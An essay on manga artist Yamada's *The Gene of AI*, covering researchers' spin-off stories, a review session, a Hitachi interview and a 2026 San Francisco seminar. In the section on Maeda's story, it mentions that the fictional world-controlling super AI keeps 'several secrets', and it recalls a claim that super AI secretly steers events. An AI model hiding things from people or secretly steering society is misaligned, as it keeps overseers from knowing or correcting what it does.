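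G eventually gives up and invites S's parents and friends to the laboratory. The robot lies among her photographs and belongings as if asleep, and he asks everyone to tell stories about her. But nobody has switched off its electronic brain, which takes in every conversation in the room. By the end it is rapidly learning to understand other minds.

Niiyama only partly followed Yamada's method. Yamada's stories start when a technology is already ordinary, whereas Niiyama's starts with G, an inventor in a basement with a machine nobody else has built, which is a much more traditional opening for a robot story. The resolution is closer to Yamada's. G and the friend who called him creepy both have a reasonable position, and the memorial gives the friend the mourning they asked for while letting G have S in the room.

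The story also contrasts with the backup case. There, the humanoid's husband has a complete copy of her from two weeks earlier, so the family can at least argue about whether the restored woman is the same person. G has only what S happened to leave behind, and because most of anyone's life goes unrecorded, his robot fails well before anyone needs to ask whether it is really her.

A 2021 volume of Yamada's *Blue Age* later included a dispute over "digital mummies". There is no evidence that Niiyama gave him the idea. Yamada had already written about Sudo's search for his mother's personality in *Red Queen*, which ended months before the researchers wrote their stories.

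### A super AI that complains about its job

Taro Maeda of Osaka University borrowed Yamada's world for a four-page story, titled *Hyper AI's Diary* in English. Its Japanese title means roughly "It's Tough Being a Super AI, Too", a play on *It's Tough Being a Man*, a long-running series of comedy films about a travelling salesman.

Maeda imagined what the super AI that controls the world of *The Gene of AI* would tell readers if it could grumble. It is conscientious, works hard every day and keeps several secrets, but its efforts go unrewarded.

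In Yamada's manga, people judge super AI from the outside, by how well things have gone. Maeda's story shows the same machine from the inside, where it seems harmless and rather put-upon. Readers who remember the murderer's claim that super AI secretly steers events may be less reassured, since Maeda's version has secrets too. But because the character is Maeda's, the story isn't evidence of how Yamada regards super AI, even in his own manga.

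### The review session

After the manuscripts came in, the contributors met Yamada to discuss them. According to the abstract of the published record by Yamada, Fukuchi and colleagues, he and the researchers considered what each of twelve stories meant and how it might affect real society. So at least some of the time, he was discussing real technology with people who were developing it.

The record has seventeen authors and is seven pages long. With little more than half a page for each of the twelve stories, even the full text can include only a few remarks by Yamada on most of them. Niiyama and Maeda are both among the authors, and their stories were probably among the twelve. The abstract attributes no verdict on either story to Yamada. The only contribution it specifically attributes to him is describing the undrawn parts of his setting.

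The stories may reflect some of his opinions. The editors let contributors revise their work after the meeting, so a suggestion from Yamada could have changed a plot or an ending, but readers can't tell from the finished version whether one did.

### The Hitachi interview

Hitachi's research and development group interviewed Yamada for a series called *きざしを捉える* ("Catching the Signs"). The group looks for early signs of change in people and considers what they might lead to, such as a new way of thinking or behaving becoming common. It uses these possibilities as questions when it tries to picture the future. Fukuchi and colleagues had noticed companies asking science fiction writers for this kind of help, and Yamada was an obvious person to ask after years of drawing families who are used to AI.

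Hitachi's summary presents the interview as a manga artist's view of what a society shared by people and AI would really be like. It lists topics including the diversity of AIs, super AI, human rights for AIs and robots, and how to depict a world beyond the singularity. The summary includes none of Yamada's answers, so it doesn't show what Yamada thinks about these topics.

Readers are most likely to misjudge Yamada's views on AI rights. He gave humanoids human rights in his fiction but gave industrial robots none, probably because he needed both for his stories. Those choices don't show whether he wants real AIs to have rights one day or thinks useful machines are owed nothing.

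"The diversity of AIs" may refer to the different kinds of AI in Yamada's manga, or to whether a society should have many AIs with different values so that no single one makes everybody's decisions. The second would be an opinion about how people should build real AI.

The summary is also undated, which matters more for this subject than for most. A conversation about living with AI in 2019 would probably have been about voice assistants and care robots, but a few years later chatbots would have been hard to avoid.

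### San Francisco, March 2026

Yamada travelled from Japan to give the keynote conversation at "Gene of Creativity", a San Francisco seminar on manga and technology, on 27 March 2026. According to the Japan Society of Northern California, it was scheduled for half an hour, with Nao Kondo, a marketing manager at Orange, as moderator. Orange's manga service released the English edition of *The Gene of AI* five weeks later, so the conversation was partly publicity, and Kondo had little reason to press him with awkward questions.

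In its 7 April report, the Consulate General of Japan in San Francisco says only that Yamada spoke about his time as a journalist and its effect on the manga, and quotes nothing he said about present-day AI. The report does show that Yamada himself sees the connection between his two careers that editors and juries had been pointing out for years.

Later in the evening, Albert Webson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, and Shoko Ugaki, Orange's chief executive, discussed AI in the manga industry on a panel that did not include Yamada. The consul general, Kotaro Otsuki, had opened the seminar by saying he was optimistic that the industry could make wide use of new technology. Yamada spoke next, but that does not mean he agreed.

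It seems a pity that the organizers did not put Yamada on the AI panel, because he was drawing manga about AI before most people began debating it. Nothing suggests that he had refused.

### Generative AI, regulation and risk

No public statement by Yamada on generative AI has turned up, either about chatbots or about using AI to draw manga. This is only weak evidence that he has never made one, because the anime began in July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and anyone interviewing him that summer would have had good reason to ask about it. The best places to look are any interviews he gave then and the archives of ITmedia, which ran his first series.

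In November 2023 *Weekly Shōnen Champion*, the magazine that had run *The Gene of AI*, published a new chapter of *Black Jack*, made with help from generative AI more than thirty years after Osamu Tezuka's death. Niiyama had imagined something like this in 2019 in the android story, where people had once made AI versions of dead performers and manga artists, but the fashion passed because these versions offered only nostalgia.

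Yamada flew to California to appear at an event that Orange helped to run. Orange uses AI in its translation studio, so the appearance is a small clue that Yamada doesn't reject all use of AI in manga. But we can infer very little from it about Yamada's view of AI that draws, the use that worries artists most, because plenty of artists might accept a machine's first draft of a translation and still object strongly to machine-made art.

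The views of Yamada's editor, Ichiro Miyazaki, are easier to find, and readers could mistake them for Yamada's. In the interview with Animehunch, Miyazaki hoped that people would keep thinking for themselves now that AI can answer almost anything at once, and would value the process of reaching an answer as well as the answer. Miyazaki introduced this as a personal opinion, though it would suit an author who leaves his endings open. Miyazaki also had the impression that more readers now wonder whether the manga's events could really happen soon.

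No statement by Yamada has turned up on how governments should regulate AI or whether it could cause a catastrophe. His manga touches on both subjects, but the stories don't show what he thinks about them. Sudo breaks the law to help his patients, but it would be rash to conclude that Yamada wants weaker regulation. Similarly, few people would read *Black Jack*, Tezuka's manga about an unlicensed surgeon, as an argument for abolishing medical licences.

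Yamada's opinions may well have changed as AI moved from his stories into his readers' daily lives. His public remarks with known dates don't show whether they did, because he was discussing other people's fiction in 2019 and his old job in 2026.
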